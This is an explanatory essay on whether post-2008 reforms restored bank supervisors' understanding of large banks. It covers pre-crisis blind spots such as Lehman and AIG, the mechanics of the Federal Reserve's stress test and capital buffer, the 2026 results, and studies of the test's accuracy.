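# Did the post-2008 reforms restore supervisors' understanding of large banks?

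## What bank supervisors could not see before 2008

Bank supervisors are public officials who examine individual banks and can order them to change. In the United States, several agencies share the work. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the groups that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees banks with a national charter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and handles failed banks. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the only bank supervisor in 2008. Supervisors read a bank's accounts and internal reports, question its managers and, in some countries, go through individual loan files. They give the bank a confidential rating, and when they want a weakness fixed they send a formal notice, which American examiners call a matter requiring attention.

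Governments supervise banks because banks are fragile. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years, so it could not repay all its customers at once. Customers with government-insured deposits also have little reason to check the bank's health, so somebody else has to do it.

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that supervisors had not understood the largest firms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that officials had lacked "a clear grasp of the financial system they were charged with overseeing". By then Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, had drawn up Basel III, a set of standards that member countries write into their own law. Some of these reforms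 give supervisors new ways to see inside banks, and others make banks safer whether or not anyone can see inside. Whether the reforms restored supervisors' understanding or only made their ignorance less dangerous depends on where the knowledge gap lay in 2008. The knowledge gap is the difference between a bank's risks and what its supervisor can work out about them.

### Capital and risk weights

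Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it never has to repay, mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, funded with 96 of borrowed money and 4 of capital. The loans can lose 4 before anyone who lent to the bank loses anything. If the loans lose 5, the bank owes more than it owns. Capital is a source of funding, not a store of cash, so a bank with plenty of capital can still have a liquidity problem, meaning that it runs out of cash because its lenders withdraw their money.

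Regulators sort capital by how reliably it absorbs losses. Shareholders' common equity takes the first loss, and regulators now call it common equity tier 1, or CET1. Before the crisis, banks needed very little of it. The FSA treated raising the minimum for core tier 1, the forerunner of CET1, from 2% to 4% as a sensible reform.

Those percentages apply to risk-weighted assets (RWA), not to everything the bank owns. The regulator gives each type of asset a weight for its riskiness, the bank multiplies, and the capital requirement is a percentage of the total. There is a worked example in the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), the post-mortem that the agency's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote at the request of the British finance minister. Under Basel I, the first international standard, a company loan carried a weight of 100% and a residential mortgage a weight of 50%, and the requirement was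 8%. For a mortgage of 100:

100 × 50% × 8% = 4

The same sum lent to a company would need 8.

A lower risk weight lets a bank hold more assets against the same capital without changing the capital ratio that outsiders see. At a weight of 50%, a bank with 4 of capital and nothing but mortgages can hold 100 of them and report a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 8%. If the weight falls to 25%, it can hold 200 and still report 8%, but a 2% loss on the mortgages would now wipe out its capital, where before it took a 4% loss. The ratio is therefore only as reliable as the weights, and under Basel II, which most British banks adopted at the start of 2008, large banks could derive weights from their own internal models of loan losses.

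### Supervisors took the banks' risk figures on trust

Regulators trusted banks' own numbers before Basel II, and that trust did the most damage in the trading book, which holds the securities and contracts that a bank means to sell. Banks measured the risk there with a statistic called value-at-risk. They applied past daily price movements, for example from the previous year, to their current positions and found the loss that would have been exceeded on only one day in a hundred. In the 1990s, regulators adopted this industry method as the basis for trading capital, and banks had to hold a multiple of the resulting figure.

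Value at risk can understate the danger because a quiet year produces a low figure even when positions are large, and a single year of prices seldom includes a disaster. The method also assumes that the bank can sell quickly. That was reasonable for government bonds, but banks filled their trading books with complex credit products that were much harder to sell, partly because those products required less capital there than elsewhere on the balance sheet. The resulting capital requirements were very low. The FSA reproduced estimates for four banks in 2007 that put capital for market risk at between 0.1% and 1.1% of trading assets. At the bank with the lowest figure, trading assets made up 57% of the balance sheet but accounted for 4% of the capital requirement.

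By its own account, the FSA had believed that a firm's managers and board were better placed than any regulator to judge the risks of the business, provided that the firm had proper systems and skilled people. Its staff therefore checked that procedures existed and seldom challenged the strategy behind them. When a bank proposed someone for a senior risk post, the FSA looked for past misconduct and mostly left the bank to judge the person's technical skill. Much of the FSA's expertise went into implementing Basel II, which barely changed the treatment of the trading book.

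Managers did not always understand their firms' risks better than supervisors did. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention, and the Commission found that senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms of the company's derivatives. A supervisor who relies on what a bank says can therefore be misinformed even when the bank is honest.

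Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, funded much of its business with repos, very short loans against securities as collateral. Lenders could refuse to renew them from one day to the next. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the investment banks, required them to plan for a year without unsecured borrowing but not for the loss of repo funding, because its officials did not imagine that lenders would turn down good collateral. In March 2008, lenders turned down good collateral from another investment bank, Bear Stearns, and the Federal Reserve and the SEC then built harsher tests. According to *March to August 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Lehman and its rival Merrill Lynch both came out billions of dollars short of cash in a Federal Reserve analysis that June, while Lehman passed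 its own tests with billions to spare.

This is one of the clearest measures of the knowledge gap from the crisis, because analyses of the same firm in the same summer gave opposite answers depending on who chose the assumptions. Outsiders could sometimes get the right answer, but they did not routinely ask the question or share what they found. The Federal Reserve and the SEC each complained that the other had withheld its analyses, and they did not sign an agreement to exchange information until July 2008, more than three months after Bear Stearns collapsed.

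The FSA compared staffing across countries and found little support for adding examiners as a remedy. A bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 OCC staff on site at any time, with others from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. A major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after planned increases, and none permanently on site. American banks failed despite their larger supervisory teams, while Canada had few supervisors per bank and came through better. A comparison of four countries cannot settle much, and the FSA had a motive to read it this way because it was defending its own budget plans. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that adding supervisors improves their understanding of a bank.

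The FSA found it useful to go through bank balance sheets in detail, which its staff had to do in 2008 and 2009 when the British government was deciding which bank assets to insure. They discovered that banks were putting significantly different values on similar trading assets, which no single bank's figures could have revealed.

Lack of information may explain only part of the supervisors' failure before 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority report, which not every commissioner signed (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*), concluded that regulators had ample power and chose not to use it. It said the SEC could have required more capital at the investment banks and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have reined in Citigroup. The Federal Reserve had also received warnings about mortgage lending from many sources. The New York Fed's own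 commissioned post-mortem, the 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, supports a similar view. The Federal Reserve later drew from it the lessons that supervisors had been too deferential, especially while banks were profitable, and that a culture of consensus had caused delay (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). If that is right, better data would have helped less than one might hope, because part of the problem was reluctance to act. Reluctance is a strong explanation for mortgages and Citigroup but a much weaker one for derivatives, where officials looked for information and could not get it.

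### Nobody could see who owed what to whom

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to pay out if a borrower defaults. Before the crisis, most derivatives were private deals between two firms, known as "over-the-counter" contracts. Those outstanding in 2008 had a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars. A 2000 law had barred federal and state governments from regulating them. Dealers did not have to report their trades, and no agency oversaw the market.

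The danger in a web of private contracts depends on their detailed terms. AIG had sold many credit default swaps on mortgage securities, and some of its contracts required it to hand over more collateral if its own credit rating fell. When the rating fell in September 2008, the demands for cash arrived together, and the government stepped in because it feared that AIG's collapse would bring down its counterparties. Predicting this would have required knowing the rating clauses and who the counterparties were, not just the total size of AIG's contracts.

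Officials could not know who would be owed how much, and when, if Lehman failed, according to *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the bankruptcy. Investment banks published the number of their derivatives contracts, the total exposure and an estimated market value, but not the terms or the counterparties. In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve economist, warned colleagues that they could not make a sensible plan without more information. New York Fed officials had met Lehman to ask for some, and the meeting "caused a stir". They were very reluctant to request the master agreements, which would identify the counterparties, because news of the request might frighten the market and start the run they feared.

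By the time supervisors badly needed the information, asking a bank for it had become dangerous, because the market could take the request as a sign that the bank was in trouble. Routine reporting in calm times avoids that problem, since the market can't infer anything about one firm from a request that every firm receives every day. This is probably the best argument for the reporting rules that came later, and it holds even if supervisors are not especially good at analyzing the data.

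### Nobody knew how a giant could be wound down

When a small bank fails, the FDIC can sell it or pay off its depositors over a weekend. No agency had a comparable routine for a firm like Lehman. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-To-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010) describes what officials did instead. They paid another firm to take over the failing one or, if no buyer came forward, supported it directly so that it could stay open. Both protected at least some uninsured creditors, and creditors who expect protection have less reason to be careful.

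Officials began drafting a better plan for a Lehman failure only in August 2008. Parkinson's "game plan" that month would have identified the Lehman activities whose sudden end could hurt the wider economy, gathered information on the likely effects, and found ways to soften them. He also recognized that Lehman's many subsidiaries and their dealings with one another would be hard to untangle. In early September the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked for a "playbook" for the failure of an investment bank, and Parkinson circulated a draft letter asking Lehman for its derivatives data. Lehman failed about a week later, before either could be of use.

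On Friday 12 September, experts from the largest commercial and investment banks met at the New York Fed and could not agree whether Lehman was solvent. Lehman had just reported billions of dollars in shareholders' equity, but the bankers thought its property assets were worth much less than its books showed. Cutting their stated value by half would have wiped out the equity. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on the Monday with liabilities of $613 billion, the largest bankruptcy in American history, as GlobalCapital's *"Once in a century event" as Lehman closes its door for good* reported that week. Britain was no better prepared when the crisis began, and had no permanent regime for winding down failed banks until the Banking Act of 2009.

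### Closing the gap and bounding it

The FSA proposed two responses to the gap in supervisors' knowledge. The first was to close the gap by giving supervisors the data and skill to work out a bank's risks without relying on the bank's word. FSA staff would analyse bank balance sheets continuously, in the detail that had exposed those inconsistent valuations. The second was to bound the gap, meaning to limit the harm a bank can do when its supervisor is wrong about it. For this the FSA wanted a backstop cap on total assets relative to capital, with no risk weights, which would work even if the supervisor had misjudged every loan on the books. It suggested that Canada's version of such a cap might help explain why Canadian banks had fared relatively well.

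Closing the gap takes skilled people and good data, and supervisors who wrongly believe they have closed it may relax their oversight at a bad time. Bounding the gap is cruder. A cap that ignores risk treats a government bond and a speculative property loan alike, which gives a bank some reason to prefer the loan.

Most of the post-2008 reforms aim at one of the blind spots described above, and several mix the two approaches.

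| Blind spot before 2008 | Reforms meant to cure it |
|---|---|
| Supervisors relied on banks' own risk figures | Stress tests on the Federal Reserve's own models; the output floor, which limits how far banks' internal models can cut their requirements |
| Nobody could see who owed what to whom in derivatives | Clearing through central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller; compulsory reporting of trades; the Office of Financial Research, a federal data office |
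| Nobody knew how a failing giant could be wound down | Living wills, in which banks describe how they could be wound down without a public rescue |

Three questions help to tell what each reform has achieved:

- Can the supervisor work out the bank's risk without taking the bank's word for it?
- Did the supervisor foresee how the bank would fail?
- If both answers are no, does the remedy still limit the harm?

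The questions about risk and foresight test whether a reform closes the gap in supervisors' understanding, and the question about harm tests whether it limits the damage that gap can do. The answers can differ, as they did for Lehman in the summer of 2008. By June, the Federal Reserve had worked out Lehman's cash risk for itself. It could not do the same for the derivatives, and the value of the property assets was still in dispute the weekend before Lehman failed. The Fed's analysts did foresee how Lehman would fail, singling out its dependence on overnight borrowing, but only after Bear Stearns had collapsed the same way. As for limiting the harm, Lehman had too little capital to survive an honest valuation of its property, and the playbook for its failure was still unfinished when it failed.

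## How the Federal Reserve's stress test works

In June 2008, Federal Reserve analysts found Lehman short of cash by using assumptions they chose themselves. The supervisory stress test applies this approach to capital every year. The Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession, uses its own models to estimate what every large bank would lose in it, and calculates how much capital each bank would have left.

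### The first test, in 2009

The first stress test was an emergency measure. Early in 2009, investors did not believe the values that banks put on their mortgages and securities, so they could not tell which banks were solvent. The Treasury and the bank supervisors responded with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), a simultaneous examination of the 19 American banking groups with more than $100 billion of assets.

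Supervisors gave the banks two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one close to the consensus forecast and one worse, along with a range of plausible loss rates for each type of loan. The banks sent back their own estimates with supporting data. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then compared the estimates across banks, checked them against their own calculations and raised the losses where a bank had been too optimistic. The bank-by-bank figures the Federal Reserve published in May 2009 were therefore the supervisors' own. Investors would have put little trust in a bank's own estimate, because they knew a bank in trouble had every reason to give a low one.

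In the worse scenario, the supervisors projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. They told ten of the 19 banks to raise a combined $75 billion or so of capital, and most of the ten raised it from private investors within months. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, later considered the test one of the turning points of the crisis. It is hard to say how much the loss estimates contributed to the test's success, because the Treasury had promised to supply the capital to any bank that could not raise it, and investors could rely on that promise even if they did not believe the estimates.

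Congress made the stress test permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act. Since a 2018 amendment, the law has required annual tests for banks with at least $250 billion in assets and periodic tests for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to revise the test. Most of the smaller banks are tested every other year, so the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in 2026 and 22 in 2025. It cautions that the totals for the two years are not fully comparable.

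### The data banks file

In 2009 supervisors corrected the banks' own projections, but within a few years the Federal Reserve was making its own, which required raw data from the banks. Large banks now file three versions of a form called FR Y-14. Every month they report each home mortgage, home-equity loan and credit card account, with details such as the borrower's credit score and payment record. Every quarter they report each corporate and commercial property loan of $1 million or more, the securities they own, and their trading and counterparty positions. Once a year they add their own projections of how they would fare under stress.

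The form lets supervisors compare the same kind of loan across all the large banks. They had nothing like it in 2008, and the FSA could make such comparisons only after the crisis had forced its staff to go through balance sheets in detail.

The data still come from the banks, though, and the Federal Reserve has limited means of checking millions of records. Its staff sometimes question banks about their submissions and make adjustments (Federal Reserve, 2025). If a bank's data are missing or too poor to use, the Federal Reserve assigns the portfolio a high loss rate, so a bank gains nothing by leaving a field blank. Plausible but wrong entries are much harder to catch.

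### The scenario

Banks can comment on a draft of the scenario, but the Federal Reserve chooses the numbers. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarterly values for 28 economic variables from early 2026 to early 2029. In the "severely adverse" scenario, investors suddenly become less willing to take risks and share prices collapse. Households and companies then cut their spending, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027.

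The table compares the last two scenarios with the real crisis. The crisis figures come from the quarterly history that the Federal Reserve publishes with its scenarios, and most cover the move from a series' best quarter to its worst.

| | Crisis of 2007–09 and its aftermath | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 9.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real GDP | 4.0% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
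| Fall in house prices | 31% | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 47% | 50% | 58% |
| Peak gap between yields on BBB-rated corporate bonds and ten-year Treasuries | 6.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Fall in ten-year Treasury yield | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

The 2026 scenario closely resembles the 2008 crisis, except that share prices fall further and house prices fall faster. Under the Federal Reserve's design rules, the scenario's fall in share prices is larger when shares have recently risen, as they did by 16% over 2025. This keeps the test from becoming easier during a boom.

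Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios*, a staff memo to the Federal Reserve's board, report that one commenter thought the paths for commercial property prices, corporate bond spreads and stock market volatility were too severe. That complaint has little historical support, since none of the three goes beyond what happened in 2008 and 2009. Another commenter feared that the new rules for writing scenarios would make them repetitive and tied to history, and so less likely to reveal risks that nobody has noticed yet. This objection is stronger, because a bank that would survive a repeat of 2008 may still be exposed to something else. For example, interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, so the kind of long-dated bonds that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 would gain value.

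### Loan losses

For most loans the Federal Reserve multiplies three estimates for each quarter, as it explains in its *Overview of Modeling Framework*:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose a company has borrowed 60 of a credit line of 100 and has a 3% chance of defaulting this quarter. Companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines, so suppose it would borrow half of the remaining 40 before defaulting, which makes the exposure 80. If the bank would recover half of the 80, the loss given default is 50%, and the expected loss is 3% × 50% × 80 = 1.2.

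The scenario changes these estimates. Rising unemployment makes more people default on their credit cards, and falling house prices cut what a bank recovers when it sells a repossessed home. The Federal Reserve uses this method for corporate and commercial property loans, mortgages, home-equity loans, credit cards and car loans. For smaller categories such as student loans, it uses a simpler model based on how write-offs have moved with the economy.

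The Federal Reserve's corporate model relies partly on banks' own judgment. When a borrower has no traded shares from which to estimate its chance of default, the Federal Reserve starts with the bank's rating of the borrower and converts it to a common scale. If the bank rates its customers too generously, the model will also understate their risk.

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects loan losses of $625 billion, or 6.9% of loans. Credit cards lost the most, $203 billion or 17.1%, followed by commercial and industrial loans at 9.0%. First mortgages lost only 1.5%, even though house prices fell by 30% in the scenario, whereas supervisors projected 8.8% in 2009. Borrowers are presumably stronger now and own more of their homes, since house prices have risen by about 37% in five years, but a difference that large also shows how much the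 results depend on the model.

Some of the bank-by-bank figures are easy to misread. Ten banks have exactly the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%, probably because of a rule for small portfolios. Banks need not report these portfolios in detail, and the Federal Reserve assigns them the median rate of the banks that do report. For most of those ten, the rate therefore doesn't reflect the bank's own cards. Morgan Stanley's loss rate on commercial and industrial loans was 48.5%, probably because of how the Federal Reserve calculates the rate. It counts losses on money that borrowers draw just before default, but divides by average outstanding balances alone, so a bank with large unused credit lines and few drawn loans can have a very high loss rate.

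Loan losses reduce a bank's profits through provisions, the money it sets aside for bad loans. The Federal Reserve assumes that a bank must always have enough set aside to cover the next four quarters of losses. It therefore projects 13 quarters of losses to calculate nine quarters of provisions, and banks have to recognise much of the loss early.

### Revenue

A bank keeps earning income during a recession, and those earnings absorb losses before its capital does. The Federal Reserve divides the earnings into 23 items of income and expense and estimates each from the scenario and the bank's characteristics. It also subtracts losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, which came to $211 billion in the 2026 test. The remainder, called pre-provision net revenue, was $719 billion for the 32 banks together over nine quarters, slightly more than their total losses of $708 billion.

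The revenue estimate can matter more than the loss estimate. Synchrony, which specialises in credit cards, had the highest loan loss rate of any bank in 2026, at 20.7%. Its CET1 ratio fell by only 0.1 points, from 12.6% to 12.5%, because the Federal Reserve projected $25.5 billion of revenue against $16.7 billion of provisions.

Banks' recent profits strongly affect these projections. The Federal Reserve (2025) explained that projected revenue rose in the 2025 test mainly because banks had been doing well and its models were "sensitive to recent data". The same thing happened in 2026. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 points in that year's test, compared with 1.8 points the year before. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026), higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each added 0.2 points to the fall, while higher net interest income reduced it by 0.5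 points and other items by 0.1.

Part of that extra income came from the scenario, in which interest rates stayed higher than in 2025, and part came from the banks' good year. The rules make the scenario harsher after a boom, but the revenue models also project more income after one. In 2026 the revenue models had the larger effect.

### Trading losses

The Federal Reserve also tests the eight of the 32 banks that have large trading operations against a global market shock, a set of sudden movements in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and credit spreads (the extra yields that risky borrowers pay). The banks report the market value of their positions and how sensitive each position is to each of these variables. If a bank reports that a group of bonds would lose $2 million for every hundredth of a percentage point that credit spreads widen, a shock that widens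 them by a full point causes a loss of about $200 million.

The shock corrects two faults of value-at-risk, the measure banks used for their trading books before the crisis. A quiet year in the markets lowered value-at-risk but does not reduce the shock, because the Federal Reserve chooses the price movements itself. The shock also allows for the time a bank would need to exit a position in a bad market, assuming one month for listed shares or government bonds and three months for complex mortgage securities.

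The banks still supply the sensitivities, however. Anyone can check the figure for a government bond, but the figure for a complex derivative comes from the bank's own pricing model, so an error in that model would pass directly into the Federal Reserve's result.

The test also depends on what a bank holds on a single day, which for the 2026 test was 17 October 2025. In the previous test, unusual client behaviour in early October 2024 left some banks with atypical positions, which greatly reduced their projected trading losses. Projected trading and counterparty losses were $37 billion in the 2026 test, or 5% of total losses, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a different date could have changed them.

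In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve applies a market shock to banks' trading books, with persistent inflation and sharply rising Treasury yields. It applies the main scenario, in which yields fall, to the loans and bonds that banks hold as long-term investments.

For each of the eight trading banks, and for BNY Mellon and State Street, which safeguard securities for clients, the Federal Reserve also assumes the sudden default of the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most. This addresses the question officials could not answer about Lehman, at least for one counterparty at a time. It does not trace losses to the banks that a second failure would hurt.

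The choice of counterparty now depends partly on the banks' own credit ratings of governments. The Federal Reserve used to exclude seven governments by name. For 2026 it instead excluded the United States and any other government whose median internal rating among the banks was AA- or better. The change matched a September 2025 decision, in which the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's capital requirement after the bank asked it to reconsider.

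### From losses to the capital ratio

The Federal Reserve puts the pieces together in one sum. For the 32 banks over nine quarters of the 2026 test, in billions of dollars, it was:

719.0 revenue − 634.7 provisions − 6.5 losses on securities − 37.1 trading and counterparty losses − 39.5 other losses = 1.2

The banks would roughly break even, but their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7%. The ratio falls first because losses from the market shock and the counterparty default land in the first quarter and provisions are heaviest early on, while revenue arrives steadily. Falling interest rates help the recovery by raising bond prices, which adds $43 billion to the banks' capital, or about a third of a percentage point to the ratio. Many of the smaller banks may leave such gains and losses out of their capital.

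The Federal Reserve assumes that each bank's assets stay constant, so a bank cannot claim that it would have cut lending to protect its capital ratio. It also calculates risk-weighted assets, the denominator of that ratio, with the standardised approach, which uses weights set by regulators, so banks' internal models do not affect the denominator.

A third assumption, that banks pay no dividends to ordinary shareholders and buy back no shares, raises projected capital ratios in the later quarters. Synchrony ends the hypothetical recession with a ratio of 18.4%, far above where it started. A real bank with impatient shareholders would not let its ratio rise that far.

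| Step | What the Federal Reserve decides | What the bank supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | All 28 variables and the market shock | Comments on the draft |
| Loan losses | The models of default, recovery and exposure | Loan records, internal ratings of companies, money already set aside |
| Revenue | The models for each item | Its past income and expenses |
| Trading losses | The size of each price movement | Market values of positions and their sensitivity to prices |
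| Counterparty default | The rule for choosing who fails | Exposures to each counterparty, internal ratings of governments |
| Capital ratio | Constant assets, regulators' risk weights | Its starting capital and its dividend plans |

The Federal Reserve now uses its own model to estimate how much a bank would lose. Relying on banks for that estimate was the main weakness before 2008. The stress test is a real attempt to close the knowledge gap, but the Federal Reserve still depends on banks to describe what they own, so the test is limited by the accuracy of their records. If a bank misunderstands its own position, as Citigroup's managers misunderstood their mortgage securities in 2007, the model starts with the same mistake.

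### The stress capital buffer

Since 2020 the test result has fed directly into each bank's capital requirement. The stress capital buffer is the larger of 2.5% and the result of this formula:

(starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned common dividends ÷ RWA)

The dividend term adds back some of the payments that the projection leaves out. If a bank's ratio falls from 12.0% to 8.5% in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5% + 0.4% = 3.9%.

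The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank, so this bank must hold at least 8.4%, plus a surcharge if it is one of the largest international banks. If the bank held exactly 8.4% when a recession like the scenario struck, losses and dividends would use up 3.9 points and leave it at the 4.5% minimum. A bank that falls below its 8.4% may stay open, but the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

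The formula was still the same in mid-2026, although the Federal Reserve has proposed averaging two years' results and changing how it calculates the dividend term. The 2.5% floor matches the fixed buffer that all banks had to hold before 2020, so for large banks the test can only raise the buffer above the old level. In the 2026 results, the CET1 ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks. Adding dividends would put some of those banks above the floor, but for many others the requirement would have been 2.5% across a wide range of model results. For those banks, the floor limits the harm from a mistaken model, and the test adds little to the requirement.

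### The review of banks' own planning

For most of the 2010s the Federal Reserve combined the numerical test with a judgment on how well each bank planned its capital. This exercise, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), began in 2011. Examiners looked at how a bank identified its risks, built its own scenarios, checked its models and reported to its board. If they found the process too weak, the Federal Reserve could object to the bank's capital plan even if the bank had plenty of capital. The bank then could not raise its dividends or buy back shares as planned, and the objection was embarrassing because it was public.

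Citigroup failed the Federal Reserve's review in 2014 even though its projected capital was above the minimum. The Federal Reserve found that the bank could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its international business, and that the bank's own scenarios did not cover the full range of its activities. Examiners had raised some of these weaknesses before. In 2018 the American arm of Deutsche Bank passed the numerical test but failed the review because its data systems and its forecasting of revenue and losses were weak.

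The models could not produce these findings, because the numerical test starts from a bank's data. In the review, supervisors asked whether the bank could put together reliable data and whether its managers knew where its losses would come from. At some of the largest banks in the country, the answer was no, years after the crisis. The threat of a public objection also gave banks a strong reason to spend money on fixing the problem.

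Banks complained that the review's standards were vague and that they could not predict what would count as a failure. Such judgments are hard for outsiders to verify. The Federal Reserve also argued that planning had improved. It exempted smaller and simpler banks from the review in 2017, gave up the power to object on these grounds for most others in 2019, and gave it up for the rest by 2021. Examiners still assess capital planning in their ordinary supervision, and the larger banks must still run their own stress tests. But a bank that does this work badly now gets a confidential rating or a matter requiring attention, and its shareholders may never hear of it.

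### The 2026 results, and why they did not count

In the 2026 test, all 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum capital ratio. Their combined ratio fell by 1.6 points, equal to about $200 billion of capital. It fell by 2.8 points in 2024, the last time the smaller banks took part, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* (2026).

The results varied widely between banks. The ratio fell most at Deutsche Bank's American arm, from 22.6% to 14.4%, but its lowest point was still above where most of the others started. First Citizens, which took the test for the first time, had the second-largest fall, from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest ratio of any bank. The ratio rose throughout at Charles Schwab, which earns most of its money from brokerage customers and makes few risky loans.

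In an ordinary year, the Federal Reserve would have used each of these figures to set the bank's buffer. But in February, four months before the results came out, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would let it correct any deficiencies in its models after hearing from the public. It had only recently published those models for comment, so it ran the 2026 test on the 2025 versions with a few adjustments.

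First Citizens therefore keeps the requirement it had before it first took the test, and banks whose projected losses shrank don't get a lower requirement either. When the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the results in June, it described large banks as well positioned to weather a severe recession.

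## How accurate the stress test is, and the decision to publish its models

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve said that large banks could weather a severe recession. Nobody can check that claim directly, because the test estimates losses in a hypothetical recession that never occurs exactly as specified. A bank that gets through the year safely hasn't confirmed the estimate, because the estimate was for different economic conditions.

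The pandemic recession gave only limited evidence of how accurate the stress test is. In the spring of 2020, American unemployment rose above 14%, higher than in any scenario the Federal Reserve had used until then, yet banks' loan losses barely rose. The government had sent money to households and companies, and lenders had let many borrowers postpone their payments. Models that link defaults to unemployment would probably have projected far heavier losses, but that doesn't show they would be wrong about a recession in which the government does less.

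### Comparing the projections with other estimates

Economists at the New York Fed built a simpler model that uses only public data. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) reports that the model's forecasts correlate significantly with the Federal Reserve's official results. This is mildly reassuring, but both models rely mainly on the crisis of 2007 to 2009 for evidence of what a severe recession looks like, so they could share the same mistake.

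The largest banks must also run the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models and publish the results. *Becoming More Alike?*, a 2014 article by three New York Fed economists (Hirtle, Kovner and McKay), compared these results with the Federal Reserve's. Close agreement would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because banks have an incentive to align their risk assessments with the Federal Reserve's, as Glasserman and Tangirala point out. If a bank's loss estimate matches the official one, both may be right, or the bank may have tuned its model to avoid awkward questions. A difference is more informative because it shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but without a recession nobody can tell which.

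### What investors learn from the results

Share prices offer a different kind of evidence, because they should not react when the Federal Reserve publishes the results if investors learn nothing new from them. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, examined nine publication dates between 2009 and 2015. Earlier researchers had averaged the price changes of all the tested banks and got mixed results. An average can hide news. If one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average change is zero even though investors have learned something about both.

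Flannery and his co-authors therefore measured the size of each share-price change over three days, ignoring its direction and adjusting for movements in the wider market. They compared it with the bank's usual changes over 120 earlier trading days. The tested banks' shares moved by 2.75% on average, and the movement was significantly larger than usual on seven of the nine dates. Trading volume was also unusually high on seven dates. The reaction was stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. Shares in large banks outside the test reacted too, especially those that normally moved with the tested banks' shares, which suggests that investors were learning about the industry as well as about individual firms.

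After the first test in 2009, however, the results had little effect on the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a bank defaults. Flannery and colleagues suggest that investors may have thought the test scenario very unlikely. Investors learned something from the later tests about what a bank's shares were worth but little about whether the bank would fail, which is what supervisors most need to know.

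A price reaction also shows only that the results were news to investors, not that they were accurate. In those years a bad result could stop a bank from paying a higher dividend, so shareholders had reason to care about the Federal Reserve's opinion even if they thought it mistaken. The paper tried to separate the two effects by looking at untested banks. If investors were reacting mainly to how the Federal Reserve would treat banks, the larger untested banks should have shown a stronger reaction than the smaller ones, since they were closest to the size at which the test would apply, but they did not.

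Glasserman, a Columbia professor who was then a consultant to the Treasury's data office, and his co-author Tangirala were more worried. They followed the 18 banks that took part in every test from 2012 to 2014 and found that projected dollar losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of that comes from size, because JPMorgan would lose more than a regional bank in any recession. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, were less predictable. Across all banks and types of loan, their correlation rose from 0.58 between the 2012 and 2013 tests to 0.74 between 2013 and 2014, or from 0.84 to 0.90 without one outlier for Goldman Sachs. Between the 2013 and 2014 tests, the correlation was 0.98 for credit card loss rates but only 0.41 for second mortgages.

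Glasserman and Tangirala's comparison of two scenarios from the 2014 test is more troubling. The "adverse" and "severely adverse" scenarios each had 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so they could have hurt different banks and different kinds of loan. Yet a straight line relating a bank's loss rates in the two scenarios explained 96% of the variation on average. Bank of America's projected losses, for example, were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario for every type of loan. A supervisor would have learned little more from running both scenarios than from running one and scaling its losses. Glasserman and Tangirala thought the pattern came from the way the test worked, since real losses would probably not rise so evenly.

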